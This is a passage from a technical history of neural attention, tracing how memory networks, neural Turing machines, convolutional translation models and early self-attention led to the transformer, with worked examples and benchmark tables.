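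A program can also compute all the dot products at once by multiplying matrices, an advantage that the Stanford paper does not discuss. If the queries are the rows of a matrix Q and the keys are the rows of a matrix K, every score is an entry of the product QK^T. After the softmax, a second multiplication combines the values. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives this form of attention from the one-word-at-a-time version. For 50 queries and 50 keys of 1,000 numbers each, the product is a table of 2,500 scores. To get the same number of scores, the additive method has to form a separate 1,000-number sum for each pair, 2.5 million numbers in all, and put every number through tanh. The two methods need a similar amount of arithmetic, but Vaswani and colleagues noted that dot products are much faster and take less memory in practice, because they can use highly optimised code for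 multiplying matrices.

Recurrent decoders could take only limited advantage of the speed of dot-product scoring. In Bahdanau's model, each context vector helps determine the next decoder state, so the next query cannot be computed until the previous round of attention is complete. The basic Stanford model applies attention after the recurrent layers, so during training a program could compute all the decoder states first and then do the attention in one multiplication. But Luong and colleagues gained 1.3 BLEU points by feeding the result of attention back into the decoder at the next step, which restored the dependence. The scoring rule that the transformer would use, apart from a scaling factor, was in print by August 2015.

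### Google's system of 2016

Attention soon became a normal part of translation models. In November 2015, *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning* cited four recent papers as evidence that attention was "crucial". In September 2016, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, by Wu, Schuster and colleagues, described the network Google had built to replace its phrase-based translator. Łukasz Kaiser, later one of the eight inventors of the transformer, was a co-author.

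Wu and colleagues' system had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Plain LSTM stacks worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight, so they added residual connections to make the deeper stack trainable. A single model scored 38.95 BLEU on English–French, more than ten points above Bahdanau's best, though it used far more computation and a vocabulary of word pieces that largely avoided unknown words.

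Google also reported that the system reduced translation errors by about 60 per cent compared with the phrase-based one. This figure is the share of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators that the new system closed, based on human ratings from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the average rating rose from 4.89 to 5.43, while human translations scored 5.50, so the system closed 87 per cent of the gap. Raters judged 500 isolated sentences for each language pair, and the result may not hold for longer documents.

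Wu and colleagues designed much of their system to keep GPUs busy despite the recurrence. As in the LSTM of Sutskever and colleagues, each layer ran on its own GPU and could start on the first word as soon as the layer below had processed it. A layer that reads backwards has to process the entire sentence before the next layer can start, so they used one only at the bottom of the encoder. They also took the attention query from the bottom layer of the decoder, because a query from the top layer would have made the lower layers wait for the whole stack to finish the previous word.

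Google's engineers knew that recurrence slowed training, so they arranged the layers and attention in their 2016 translation system, GNMT, to allow more parallel computation. Training the English–French model still took about six days on 96 GPUs. They used attention only to connect the encoder and decoder LSTM stacks, and computed it with a small network with one hidden layer, much like Bahdanau's.

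## Memory networks and neural Turing machines, 2014–2017

While translation researchers were using attention to connect recurrent networks, groups at Google DeepMind and Facebook AI Research wanted to give a network a memory it could read from, as a computer program does. A recurrent network has only its state vector, which Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) argued in *Memory Networks* is usually too small and too compressed to keep facts accurately. By March 2015 this line of work had produced a network that matched a query against stored keys by dot product, used a softmax to weight and average separate values, and repeated the operation up to seven times. In several ways this network was closer to the transformer than Google's 2016 translation system was.

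### A memory with read and write heads

Alex Graves, whose handwriting network had moved a soft window along a text, later applied soft selection to a general-purpose memory. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected an ordinary neural network, called the controller, to a table of 128 rows with 20 numbers each. At every step the controller reads from the table and writes to it through "heads", named after the parts of a Turing machine that read and write its tape.

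To find something by its content, a head produces a vector k and compares it with every row M_i by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths. A softmax converts the similarities into weights:

w_i = exp(β cos(k, M_i)) / (exp(β cos(k, M_1)) + … + exp(β cos(k, M_128)))

The head returns the weighted average of the rows. Graves and colleagues called k a key, but in current terms it is the query, and each row serves as both key and value. The controller also outputs a number β, which sets how strongly the weights favour the rows most similar to k. If one row matches k exactly and the other 127 are at right angles to it, the matching row gets 2 per cent of the weight when β is 1 and 99 per cent when β is 10.

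A head writes using the same kind of weights. It erases part of each row in proportion to the row's weight, then adds a new vector to each row in the same proportion. The addition is the outer product of the weights and the new vector, so the write is a fast-weight update that can also delete.

Heads can also use location-based addressing to move to a neighbouring row, regardless of what it contains. Graves and colleagues pointed out that content-based addressing could in principle do this too, since a row can include information about its own location. They kept the separate mechanism because it proved essential for some kinds of generalisation. *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines* (2016) notes that recent designs tended to drop location-based addressing. The transformer finds everything by content, and adds positional encodings to its vectors so that they include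 location information.

The experiments used simple algorithmic tasks. After training on copying sequences of up to 20 random vectors, the neural Turing machine copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed the rest out of place. An LSTM failed soon after 20. In another task, the network saw a list of items, then one item from the list, and had to output the item that followed it. The neural Turing machine learned this almost perfectly within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million. These results show the value of a separate memory, but the machine still had to process a sequence one step at a time, because what it read depended on earlier writes.

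### Selecting one sentence at a time

Weston posted the first version of *Memory Networks* on 15 October 2014, just before the neural Turing machine appeared. According to a 2016 blog commentary, *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015*, the two groups probably worked independently. The Facebook design stores each sentence of a story in its own slot, scores each sentence against the question, and selects the one with the highest score. For the question "Where is the milk now?", it might select "Joe left the milk". It then scores all the sentences again, using both the question and the selected sentence, and finds "Joe travelled to the office". A final component turns these into the answer "office".

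The version with two selections correctly answered 99.9 per cent of the hardest questions about a simulated world in which people moved objects between rooms. The version with one selection correctly answered 44.4 per cent, and an LSTM 29.0 per cent.

But Weston and colleagues trained the two-selection network with labels marking the sentences needed for each answer, which the LSTM did not receive. They used these labels because training cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice in small steps. Such labels are easy to produce in a simulation but rarely exist for ordinary text.

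One advantage of hard selection over averaging is that the network doesn't have to score every stored fact. Weston and colleagues stored 14 million facts, grouped similar words into clusters, and scored only the facts that shared a cluster with the question. This made the search about 80 times faster and lowered their accuracy measure only from 0.72 to 0.71.

### End-to-end memory networks

In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam, Weston and Fergus (2015) replaced the hard choice of memory with a softmax, so the network could learn from questions and answers alone. They described the model both as a continuous memory network and as a version of Bahdanau's translation model that reads its memory several times before each output.

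The network turns each stored sentence x_i into two vectors. One learned matrix, A, produces the input vector m_i, which the network uses for matching. Another, C, produces the output vector c_i, which holds what the network will return. A third matrix turns the question into a vector u. One reading of the memory, called a hop, has three steps:

p_i = softmax(u · m_i)

o = p_1 c_1 + p_2 c_2 + … + p_n c_n

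u' = u + o

The new vector u' is the query for the next hop. After the last hop, the network multiplies the final vector by one more matrix and applies a softmax to choose the answer.

A small example shows why it helps to match with one vector, m, and return another, c. Suppose the question "Where is the milk?" has u = (2, 0). The memory holds "John took the milk", with m = (2, 0) and c = (−2, 2), and "John moved to the hallway", with m = (0, 2) and c = (1, 1). The dot products of u with each m are 4 and 0, so the first sentence gets 98 per cent of the weight. The output is about (−1.95, 1.98), and adding it to u gives u' of about (0.05, 1.98), which in effect represents John rather than the milk. If the second hop uses the same m vectors, the hallway sentence gets 98 per cent of the weight. If the network had returned m instead of c, u' would have been about (3.96, 0.04), and the second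 hop would have given "John took the milk" even more weight than the first.

Trained networks behaved in a similar way. In one story from the tests, a network trained without labels for which sentences mattered put 88 per cent of its weight on "John took the milk there" in the first hop and nearly all of its weight on the same sentence in the second. In the third hop it shifted its weight to "John moved to the hallway" and answered correctly.

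Adding up word vectors to represent a sentence loses the order of the words, and a softmax over sentences ignores the order of events. Sukhbaatar and colleagues dealt with the two problems separately. Within a sentence of J words, they multiplied entry k of the vector for word j by

(1 − j/J) − (k/d)(1 − 2j/J)

where d is the length of the vector. For three words and vectors of two numbers, the multipliers are (0.5, 0.33), (0.5, 0.67) and (0.5, 1), so "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" get different sums. They called this position encoding. For the order of events they added a learned vector to each m_i, and another to each c_i, according to how many sentences back from the question it stood. This temporal encoding is more like the transformer's positional encoding, because it adds a vector for each position instead of multiplying.

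### What repeated hops achieved

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) supplied the test, which has 20 types of artificial question that require skills such as counting, deduction or combining facts. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained one network on all 20 types and varied the number of hops.

| Questions | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
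| All types, 1,000 training questions each | 25.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |
| Needing one fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Needing two facts | 62.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Needing three facts | 76.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| All types, 10,000 training questions each | 24.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Most of the improvement from adding hops came with the second, on questions that need more than one fact, as expected from the design. The third hop helped less, and with the smaller training set it did not help even on questions that need three facts. The best end-to-end network trained on 1,000 questions per type got 12.4 per cent wrong, compared with 51.3 per cent for an LSTM and 6.7 per cent for the memory network trained on labelled sentences. Every end-to-end version trained on 1,000 questions per type failed more than 80 per cent of the questions about finding a path between two places. A larger network trained on 10,000 questions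 per type, which also set negative entries of u to zero after each hop, failed 2.3 per cent of these path questions.

Training was less reliable than these averages suggest. On some types of question, the same network succeeded or failed badly depending on its random starting weights, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. An automated researcher that ran each design only once could easily have discarded this one. In some experiments, the team also began training without the softmax in the memory layers and restored it later. Without the softmax, each hop weights the values by plain dot products, as purely additive fast weights do. On induction questions, starting without the softmax reduced the error rate from over 50 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

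The same network also worked as a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues stored up to 200 preceding words in memory, one per slot, and used a constant vector as the first query. The network carried no state from word to word. The only recurrence was over hops, and every hop used the same weights, so extra hops added computation but no parameters.

Researchers score language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 115 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 115 equally likely words, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, increasing a memory network's hops from two to seven reduced perplexity from 121 to 114, and a longer memory reduced it to 111, compared with 115 for an LSTM. On Text8, a larger collection taken from Wikipedia, the same increase in hops reduced perplexity from 187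 to 147, compared with 154 for the LSTM.

These leads over the LSTM are small. The Text8 figures came from single runs, much larger LSTMs already did better on Penn Treebank, and other researchers had tuned the comparison LSTM on Penn Treebank but hardly at all on Text8. Even so, in 2015 a language model that read earlier words only through attention roughly matched a recurrent one of moderate size. Its predictions for different words in a training text did not depend on one another, so a program could have computed them in parallel. Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented the repeated hops as the main benefit and did not argue that the model would train faster.

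### Separating what is matched from what is returned

Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, gave the names "key" and "value" to the part of a memory used for matching and the part used for output. Their network matches the question against the keys and returns a weighted average of the values. If the memory stores the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key is the film and the relation "directed by", and the value is "Ridley Scott". When the source is an encyclopedia article, the key can be a window of seven words, and the value can be the name in the middle of the window or the article's title.

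They tested it on questions about films, using three sources of knowledge. The percentages are for correct first answers.

| Source | Memory network | Key-value memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Database made by people | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| Facts extracted by software | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | 69.9 | 76.2 |

Miller and colleagues described the 2015 network as the special case in which key and value are the same. Both did come from the same stored text, but the network used a different matrix to turn that text into each vector. Their own network used different text for keys and values but one shared matrix. The transformer follows the 2015 arrangement, deriving keys and values from the same vectors with different learned matrices, so nobody has to decide in advance what goes into each.

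*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) divided each memory row into a learned address and its content. In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling* (2017), Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues brought this separation to a recurrent language model, an LSTM that attended to its own recent outputs. They suspected that training was difficult because each output vector had to predict the next word, act as a key and act as a value, so they split it into three parts. With the same total number of parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 85.2 for a plain LSTM to 82.0 with ordinary attention, 78.2 with separate keys and values, and 75.8 with all three parts separate. Their model compared the current key with earlier keys, whereas a transformer compares a separate query with the keys.

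Daniluk and colleagues' main finding was that their model mostly used the last five positions and that a longer window barely helped. A simpler network without attention, which combined parts of the LSTM's last three outputs, scored 75.9. They concluded that it was "notoriously hard" to train language models to use distant words. These results, published four months before the transformer, were some reason to doubt that attention could replace recurrence. But they tested windows of at most 15 positions and sent the training signal back through only 20 steps, and the LSTM could already carry some of the earlier context forward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose model had no LSTM, found that some hops spread their weight over the whole memory of 100 words.

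### From hops to layers

Most of a transformer layer has a counterpart in this work.

| Memory models | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Question vector u | Query |
| Input vector m_i | Key |
| Output vector c_i | Value |
| Softmax of dot products | The same, with the dot products scaled down |
| u + o | Residual connection |
| One hop | One attention step in a layer |
| Temporal encoding | Positional encoding |
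| Several read heads in a neural Turing machine | Multi-head attention |
| Negative entries set to zero in all or half of u after each hop (some versions only) | Small network applied to each position |

The last of these matches is loose, because the transformer's small network has two learned layers of its own. The heads match only partly, because those of a neural Turing machine all compare their queries with the same rows, while each transformer head also has its own learned versions of the keys and values. The match between u + o and the residual connection is exact in form, and researchers noticed it at the time. *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) discusses memory hops alongside shortcut connections, which include residual connections.

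The decoder is the part of the transformer that most resembles a memory network. Each of its six layers reads the encoder's finished output and adds the result to the decoder's own vectors. This amounts to six hops over a fixed memory, although each position in the translation has its own query.

The designs differ in the encoder. In an end-to-end memory network, each hop updates a single vector, u. The vectors for the stored sentences may also differ between hops if the hops use different matrices, but each depends only on its own sentence and its place in the story, so a program could calculate all of them before receiving the question. The vector for "John took the milk there" therefore never includes where John went next, and only u can combine the two facts.

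Ignoring the heads, scaling, normalisation and small network, a transformer layer instead computes

x_i' = x_i + p_i1 V x_1 + p_i2 V x_2 + … + p_in V x_n

for every position i, where V is a learned matrix and the weights p_ij come from a softmax over the dot products of position i's query with all the keys. The next layer derives its queries, keys and values from these new vectors. This takes two changes to the memory network. Every slot has to issue its own query, and the results have to replace the contents of the memory. Information about John's move could then reach the milk sentence in the first layer, and later layers could build on the combination.

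These seemingly small changes greatly increase the computation. Three hops over 50 sentences require 150 comparisons, while six encoder layers over 50 tokens require 15,000 for each head. There was little reason to do that much computation to answer a single question about a short story. It is easier to justify in translation, where the system needs a useful representation of every word.

The neural Turing machine rewrote its memory through a controller that worked one step at a time. A transformer has no controller and updates all its positions together. It also has no memory that lasts beyond the text it is processing, and researchers have since tried to add one. *LM2* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attached a separate memory to a transformer, which reads the memory by attention and updates it through gates.

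### Influence or resemblance

Vaswani and colleagues discussed memory networks in a single sentence, which describes end-to-end memory networks as using "a recurrent attention mechanism instead of sequence-aligned recurrence" and mentions their good results on simple question answering and language modelling. The reference list includes Sukhbaatar and colleagues' paper, but not the neural Turing machine, the original memory networks, or the work of Miller or Daniluk. Vaswani and colleagues cited other sources for the transformer components that match those in memory networks. They credited the residual connection to an image-recognition network, cited a convolutional translation model for learned positional encodings, and compared the decoder's reading of the encoder with earlier translation systems.

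This makes direct copying unlikely, though reference lists don't include everything people have read. The team clearly knew the 2015 model, and in their one sentence about it they identified the feature that mattered most to them, the absence of recurrence over words. They also used the phrase "memory keys and values" for what the decoder reads. One of them, Łukasz Kaiser, had co-written a 2016 paper called *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, so at least one member of the team had worked on how memory relates to attention. Some influence may also have been indirect. The first example of self-attention that Vaswani and colleagues cited is a 2016 model, which Daniluk and colleagues describe as replacing the LSTM's memory cell with a memory network.

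Memory research overlapped with other work on attention. Graves and colleagues cited Bahdanau's translation model as a precursor. The order of publication therefore does not fit Fleuret's account, in the course slides *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*, that researchers developed attention to give networks memory-like modules and later used it mainly for translation. Weston and colleagues described Bahdanau's model as a memory network whose memory covers a single sentence. They also listed Schmidhuber's fast weights among earlier attempts at a memory that a network can write to.

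Sukhbaatar and colleagues had released their code, so a researcher in early 2017 could have started from a working program with separate keys and values, dot-product scores, a softmax, additive updates and learned position vectors. The 2017 team may or may not have borrowed these parts, and anyone starting from them would still have needed a reason to let the stored items query one another.

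## Sequence models without recurrence, 2015 to May 2017

In 2016 researchers began to use self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another, at first inside a recurrent network and then, for one narrow task, without one. Around the same time, other groups were building models that compute all positions of a sequence in parallel, mostly using convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours. By May 2017, replacing the convolutions in the best convolutional translation system with self-attention would have produced a rough version of the transformer.

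### Attention inside an LSTM

In an ordinary LSTM, anything the network needs from earlier in the text has to survive every update in between. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, let the network look back instead. Their version stores a state h_i for every word it has read. When it reaches word t, with vector x_t, it scores each earlier word i:

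score_i = v · tanh(A h_i + B x_t + C s_(t-1))

A, B and C are learned matrices, v is a learned vector, and s_(t-1) is the summary from the previous word. The formula is close to Bahdanau's additive score, except that the stored states come from the text the network is still reading. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The weighted average of the stored states becomes the new summary s_t, which replaces the previous state in the LSTM's update. In "The FBI is chasing a criminal on the run", the network can use "criminal" directly when it reaches "run".

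Cheng and colleagues called this intra-attention. On Penn Treebank, with 300 units, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 115, and intra-attention reduced it to 108. With three layers it reached 102, while the best of the other three-layer LSTMs they tested reached 107. Much of the attention still went to recent words.

The design could not speed up training, because each summary depends on the one before. Cheng and colleagues wanted to imitate a person reading from left to right, and to help the network relate words to one another without compressing the whole text into one vector. They were not trying to remove the recurrence.

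### Attend, compare and aggregate

Later in 2016, Parikh, Täckström and two colleagues, all at Google, dropped the recurrent network entirely in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*. One of the two colleagues was Jakob Uszkoreit, whom Vaswani and colleagues credit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention.

Parikh and colleagues worked on the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose that, according to the first sentence, Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. "Bob is awake" follows from it, and "It is sunny outside" contradicts it. They argued that a system can often classify such pairs correctly by matching "awake" with "cannot sleep", or "sunny" with "thunder and lightning", without representing the meaning of the whole sentence.

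The model starts from a vector a_i for each word of the first sentence and b_j for each word of the second. In the attend step, a small network F transforms every vector, and a dot product scores each pair:

e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j)

F processes each word separately. Two sentences of 20 and 10 words therefore need 30 runs of F and 200 dot products, while a network that took each pair of words as input would need 200 runs. Each a_i then gets a weighted average of the b vectors, called β_i, with weights from a softmax over the second sentence. Each b_j likewise gets a weighted average of the a vectors, called α_j, with weights from a softmax over the first sentence. For "awake", this average should consist largely of the vectors for "cannot" and "sleep".

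In the compare step, another network, G, combines each word with its average into a comparison vector, G(a_i, β_i) or G(b_j, α_j). In the aggregate step, the model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a final network turns the two sums into scores for the three possible answers.

The table gives results on the Stanford Natural Language Inference test set of 9,824 sentence pairs. The parameter counts exclude the word vectors.

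| Model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 252,000 | 83.5 |
| Matching LSTM | 1.9 million | 86.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' LSTM with intra-attention | 3.4 million | 86.3 |
| Attend, compare and aggregate | 382,000 | 86.3 |
| The same, with intra-sentence attention | 582,000 | 86.8 |

The model without recurrence matched the best LSTM while using about a ninth as many parameters. But it ignored word order, since shuffling the words doesn't change the averages or sums. In one test pair, the first sentence described horses pulling a carriage that held people and a dog, and the second was "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog". The new model missed the contradiction, which two earlier models that process words in order had recognised.

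The optional intra-sentence attention in the last row supplies some of the missing context. Before the attend step, each word attends to its own sentence:

a_i' = w_i1 a_1 + w_i2 a_2 + … + w_in a_n

The weights w_ij come from a softmax over the scores F'(a_i) · F'(a_j) + d_(i−j), where F' is another small network and d_(i−j) is a learned number for each distance between words. All distances above ten share one value. The model then concatenates a_i and a_i' and uses the result in place of a_i.

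This is self-attention with dot-product scores, a softmax and information about position, and it can run on all words at once. It differs from the transformer in several ways. The same network F' produces both queries and keys, so apart from the distance term, the score between "bank" and "river" is the same in both directions. The values are the unchanged word vectors. The model has only one such layer, with one head, and concatenates the result with the original vector instead of adding them.

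Intra-sentence attention improved accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 50 test pairs, but it also added 200,000 parameters. Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion to this task, where they thought comparing pairs of words mattered more than representing whole sentences. They also pointed out that for sentences with fewer words than the word vectors have dimensions, the model's total work grows at the same rate as an LSTM's, but a program can do it in parallel across the sentence.

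Later tests on more tasks favoured the LSTM. Lan and Xu (2018), in *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference*, reimplemented the Google model and got 85.6 per cent on the Stanford test. A similar model that encoded each sentence with LSTMs got 87.0 per cent and did better on all eight datasets, although it took about 22 times as long to train per sentence pair. Lan and Xu concluded that context from an LSTM was critical. But their version of the Google model had about 380,000 parameters, which matches the original version without intra-sentence attention. They therefore compared a model that got context from an LSTM with one that had no context, and did not test whether self-attention could have supplied it.

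### Self-attention on top of recurrence

Most work on self-attention in early 2017 kept the LSTM. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017) represents a sentence by several vectors, each meant to cover a different aspect. A bidirectional LSTM first produces a state for every word. A small network then gives each state several scores, one for each vector. For each vector, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the vector is the weighted average of the states. The queries are in effect constants learned in training, so the attention does not compare words with one another.

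The averages could all give most weight to the same words, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that grows when the sets of weights overlap. The model predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with 64.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.0 per cent for an LSTM that kept the largest value of each entry across the sentence. It ran several attention operations side by side on one sentence and was in print by March 2017, three months before multi-head attention.

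Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used self-attention in the decoder. Systems that summarise long documents often repeat themselves, so this decoder attended to what it had already generated as well as to the source. According to *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018), the decoder was still an LSTM, and the result of this attention was an extra input for predicting the next word.

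### The Neural GPU

The other way to avoid recurrence was to use convolutions. A convolution computes a new vector at each position from a small window around it, using the same learned weights everywhere. The result at one position doesn't depend on the result at another, so a GPU can compute them all at once. However, a single layer can connect only nearby words. With a window of three words, for example, it cannot connect the first word of a sentence with the tenth.

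*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, November 2015) presented a parallel alternative to the neural Turing machine, whose long chain of steps made it slow and hard to train. The Neural GPU writes the whole input into memory, then updates every position at once by convolution. Gates taken from a simplified relative of the LSTM control how much of each old vector is kept. An input of n symbols goes through n rounds of updates, which is enough for information to cross the whole input, but the number of sequential steps still grows with length.

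Kaiser and Sutskever tested the Neural GPU on arithmetic. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, the best Neural GPUs added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error. An LSTM with attention failed at every 100-bit addition. However, each Neural GPU result came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights, and usually only a few of these runs worked at 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever reported no translation results but described language as a promising next step.

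Kaiser and Bengio (2016) took that step the following year in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (This is Samy Bengio of Google, not Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal laboratory.) They defined an active memory as one in which every part changes at every step, whereas attention reads from a memory that mostly stays the same. The original Neural GPU scored below 5 BLEU on English–French translation. Kaiser and Bengio attributed this to the model choosing each output word without taking account of the others. When a sentence has two good translations, such a model can easily combine the start of one with the end of the other.

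Letting each word depend on the previous one was not enough, so the Extended Neural GPU writes each chosen word into memory and updates the whole memory before choosing the next. It scored 29.6 BLEU, compared with 26.4 for a similarly sized recurrent model with attention. But the perplexities were almost equal, at 3.3 and 3.4, and the two models used different procedures for choosing the final translation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that active memory could match attention than that it was better. The new decoder also brought back a step-by-step dependence between output words, which Kaiser and Bengio considered necessary for good results.

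They also described a weakness of attention. To add two numbers written one after the other, a network must attend to a digit from each at the same time, but a softmax tends to concentrate on one item. They concluded that the task requires two attention heads. A softmax can divide its weight between two digits, but the network then receives only their average. Vaswani and colleagues later gave a similar reason for using multiple heads.

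Kaiser and Bengio ended by looking forward to models that would combine active memory with attention. They did not say how. In its simplest form, their active memory updates all positions by

s' = s + U * s

where U * s is a convolution with learned weights U. If attention takes the place of the convolution, the result is the basic transformer update from the previous section. The weights of a convolution depend only on how far apart two positions are, while those of attention depend on what the positions contain.

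### ByteNet and the case for short paths

*Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016), from Google DeepMind, showed that a decoder could use its earlier output without recurrence. Its model, ByteNet, is a stack of convolutions that works on individual characters. A mask like the transformer's hides later characters, so during training the decoder can predict every character in parallel, each from those before it.

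ByteNet connects distant characters with dilated convolutions, whose windows have gaps. Each decoder layer combines three positions. In the first layer, these are the current character and the two before it. The positions are 2 apart in the second layer, then 4, 8 and 16 apart in the next three, after which the pattern repeats. Five such layers reach back 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 62 characters, while five layers without gaps would reach back ten.

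ByteNet keeps residual connections and layer normalisation from earlier networks but drops attention, which would need 90,000 comparisons between two texts of 300 characters. Its decoder is stacked directly on the encoder, so position 40 of the translation takes input from position 40 of the encoder's output. For English–German, the encoder produces 1.2 positions for every source character, since German sentences tend to be longer.

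On the 2014 English–German test, ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU. Google's recurrent system scored 22.62 with characters and 24.61 with word pieces. The ByteNet paper's introduction gives ByteNet's score as 22.85 instead of the 23.75 in its tables, which would reduce its lead over the character-based system to 0.23.

The design goals of Kalchbrenner and colleagues matter more to the history of the transformer than their model's score. They wanted running time to grow only in proportion to length, computation to run in parallel along the sequence, signals to travel short paths between tokens, and the representation of the source to grow with its length. They compared earlier models on these points and noted that in a recurrent model with attention, the path from a source token to the output is one step, but the path between tokens of the translation grows with the length of the text. Attention had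 already shortened the first kind of path, and the comparison makes it easy to see that it might shorten the second too. But Kalchbrenner and colleagues thought attention required too much computation, so they shortened the paths with dilated convolutions.

### Quasi-recurrent networks

A month after ByteNet, a group at Salesforce proposed a compromise that kept a small amount of recurrence. In *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016), convolutions first compute a candidate vector z_t and a gate f_t for every position in parallel. Only a simple mixing step then runs through the sequence in order:

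h_t = f_t h_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) z_t

The multiplication is entry by entry. If an entry of f_t is 0.9, the new state keeps 90 per cent of the old value and takes 10 per cent from the candidate. An LSTM multiplies its state by large learned matrices at every step, while this formula contains no learned weights and takes very little time.

The network was up to 16 times as fast as an optimised LSTM, but the advantage shrank with larger batches, because an LSTM leaves less of the GPU idle when it has many sequences to process at once. A layer processing eight sequences of 512 tokens ran 16.9 times as fast, while one processing 256 such sequences ran only 1.3 times as fast.

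For translation, Bradbury and colleagues added dot-product attention between decoder and encoder. On German–English talks, processed character by character, the model scored 19.41 BLEU against 16.53 for an LSTM of the same size, and each pass through the training data took one hour instead of 4.2. Two earlier word-level systems had scored 20.2 and 24.0. Bradbury and colleagues noticed that the attention step took much less time than the rest of the network, even though its work grew with the square of the sequence length. But they believed that some aspects of meaning "require long-distance context and must be computed recurrently".

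### ConvS2S

*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, May 2017) combined convolutions with much more attention. Its system, ConvS2S, came from Facebook AI Research and used no recurrence. It added a learned position vector to each word vector, passed the results through a stack of convolutions with residual connections, and masked later words in the decoder.

Every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final output. At decoder position i, the layer computes a vector d_i from the decoder's state and the previous word. The score for source word j is the dot product of d_i and the encoder's output z_j. The value is z_j + e_j, where e_j is the original word vector with its position added, so the decoder receives both the word in context and the word itself. The layer then adds the attention output to the decoder's state. Gehring and colleagues compared the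 use of z_j as key and z_j + e_j as value to key-value memory networks, and the repeated attention to the hops in the memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues.

With ConvS2S, convolutions became a serious alternative to recurrence. Averaged over several runs, the model scored 25.16 BLEU on English–German, half a point above Google's recurrent system, and 40.51 on English–French, 1.6 points above the version of Google's system trained in the same way. The English–French model still took about 37 days to train on eight GPUs, although this was roughly half the GPU time that Google's system had needed.

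Gehring and colleagues also measured the contribution of individual parts in a smaller English–German model. Using attention in all five decoder layers instead of only the first raised BLEU from 21.26 to 21.63, lowered perplexity from 7.15 to 6.65, and slowed training by only 4 per cent. This largely removed the objection that attention was too slow, at least for sentences split into words or word pieces, since splitting them into characters would make the sequences several times as long.

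Removing all the position vectors lowered the score by only 0.5 BLEU, because a convolution is sensitive to the order of the words in its window. Convolutions also have a limited range, which in the English–French decoder was only 25 words of the translation it was producing.

### What each kind of layer costs

Vaswani and colleagues placed the transformer alongside the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S as another attempt to reduce sequential computation. They justified self-attention by the computation per layer, the number of steps that must happen in order, and the longest path between two positions. Bradbury and colleagues had summarised ByteNet's goals in almost the same terms in November 2016.

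The table applies the formulas from the 2017 paper to a sentence of n = 50 tokens, with vectors of d = 512 numbers and a convolution window of k = 3.

| Layer | Operations | Result | Sequential steps | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n × d² | 13.1 million | 50 | 50 |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | 39.3 million | 1 | About 17 layers, or 4 if dilated |
| Self-attention | n² × d | 1.3 million | 1 | 1 |

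These formulas describe how each quantity grows and leave out constant factors. The path of 17 layers, for example, comes from dividing n by k, but if each window is centred on its own word, a signal moves only one position per layer and needs 49 layers to get from the first word to the last. Similarly, the "1" for sequential steps means a fixed number of steps, regardless of the length of the text.

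According to the table, self-attention needs a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer. This is misleading, because n² × d covers only the comparisons between tokens and the averaging of their values. The formula leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and a fourth that transforms the combined output of the heads. Each of these four projections takes n × d² operations:

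4 × 50 × 512² = 52.4 million

Computing the scores and averaging the values takes another 2 × 50² × 512 = 2.6 million, for a total of 55 million. This part grows with the square of the length, but it is less than 5 per cent of the work here and would equal the projections only at 1,024 tokens.

When every matrix in the recurrent layers is counted too, a simple recurrent layer takes 26 million multiplications and an LSTM layer takes 105 million. Self-attention takes about twice as many as the simple recurrent layer and about half as many as the LSTM. The small network that follows attention in each transformer layer adds another 105 million. Parikh and colleagues had given a more complete formula in 2016, with one term for the learned networks and another for the comparisons.

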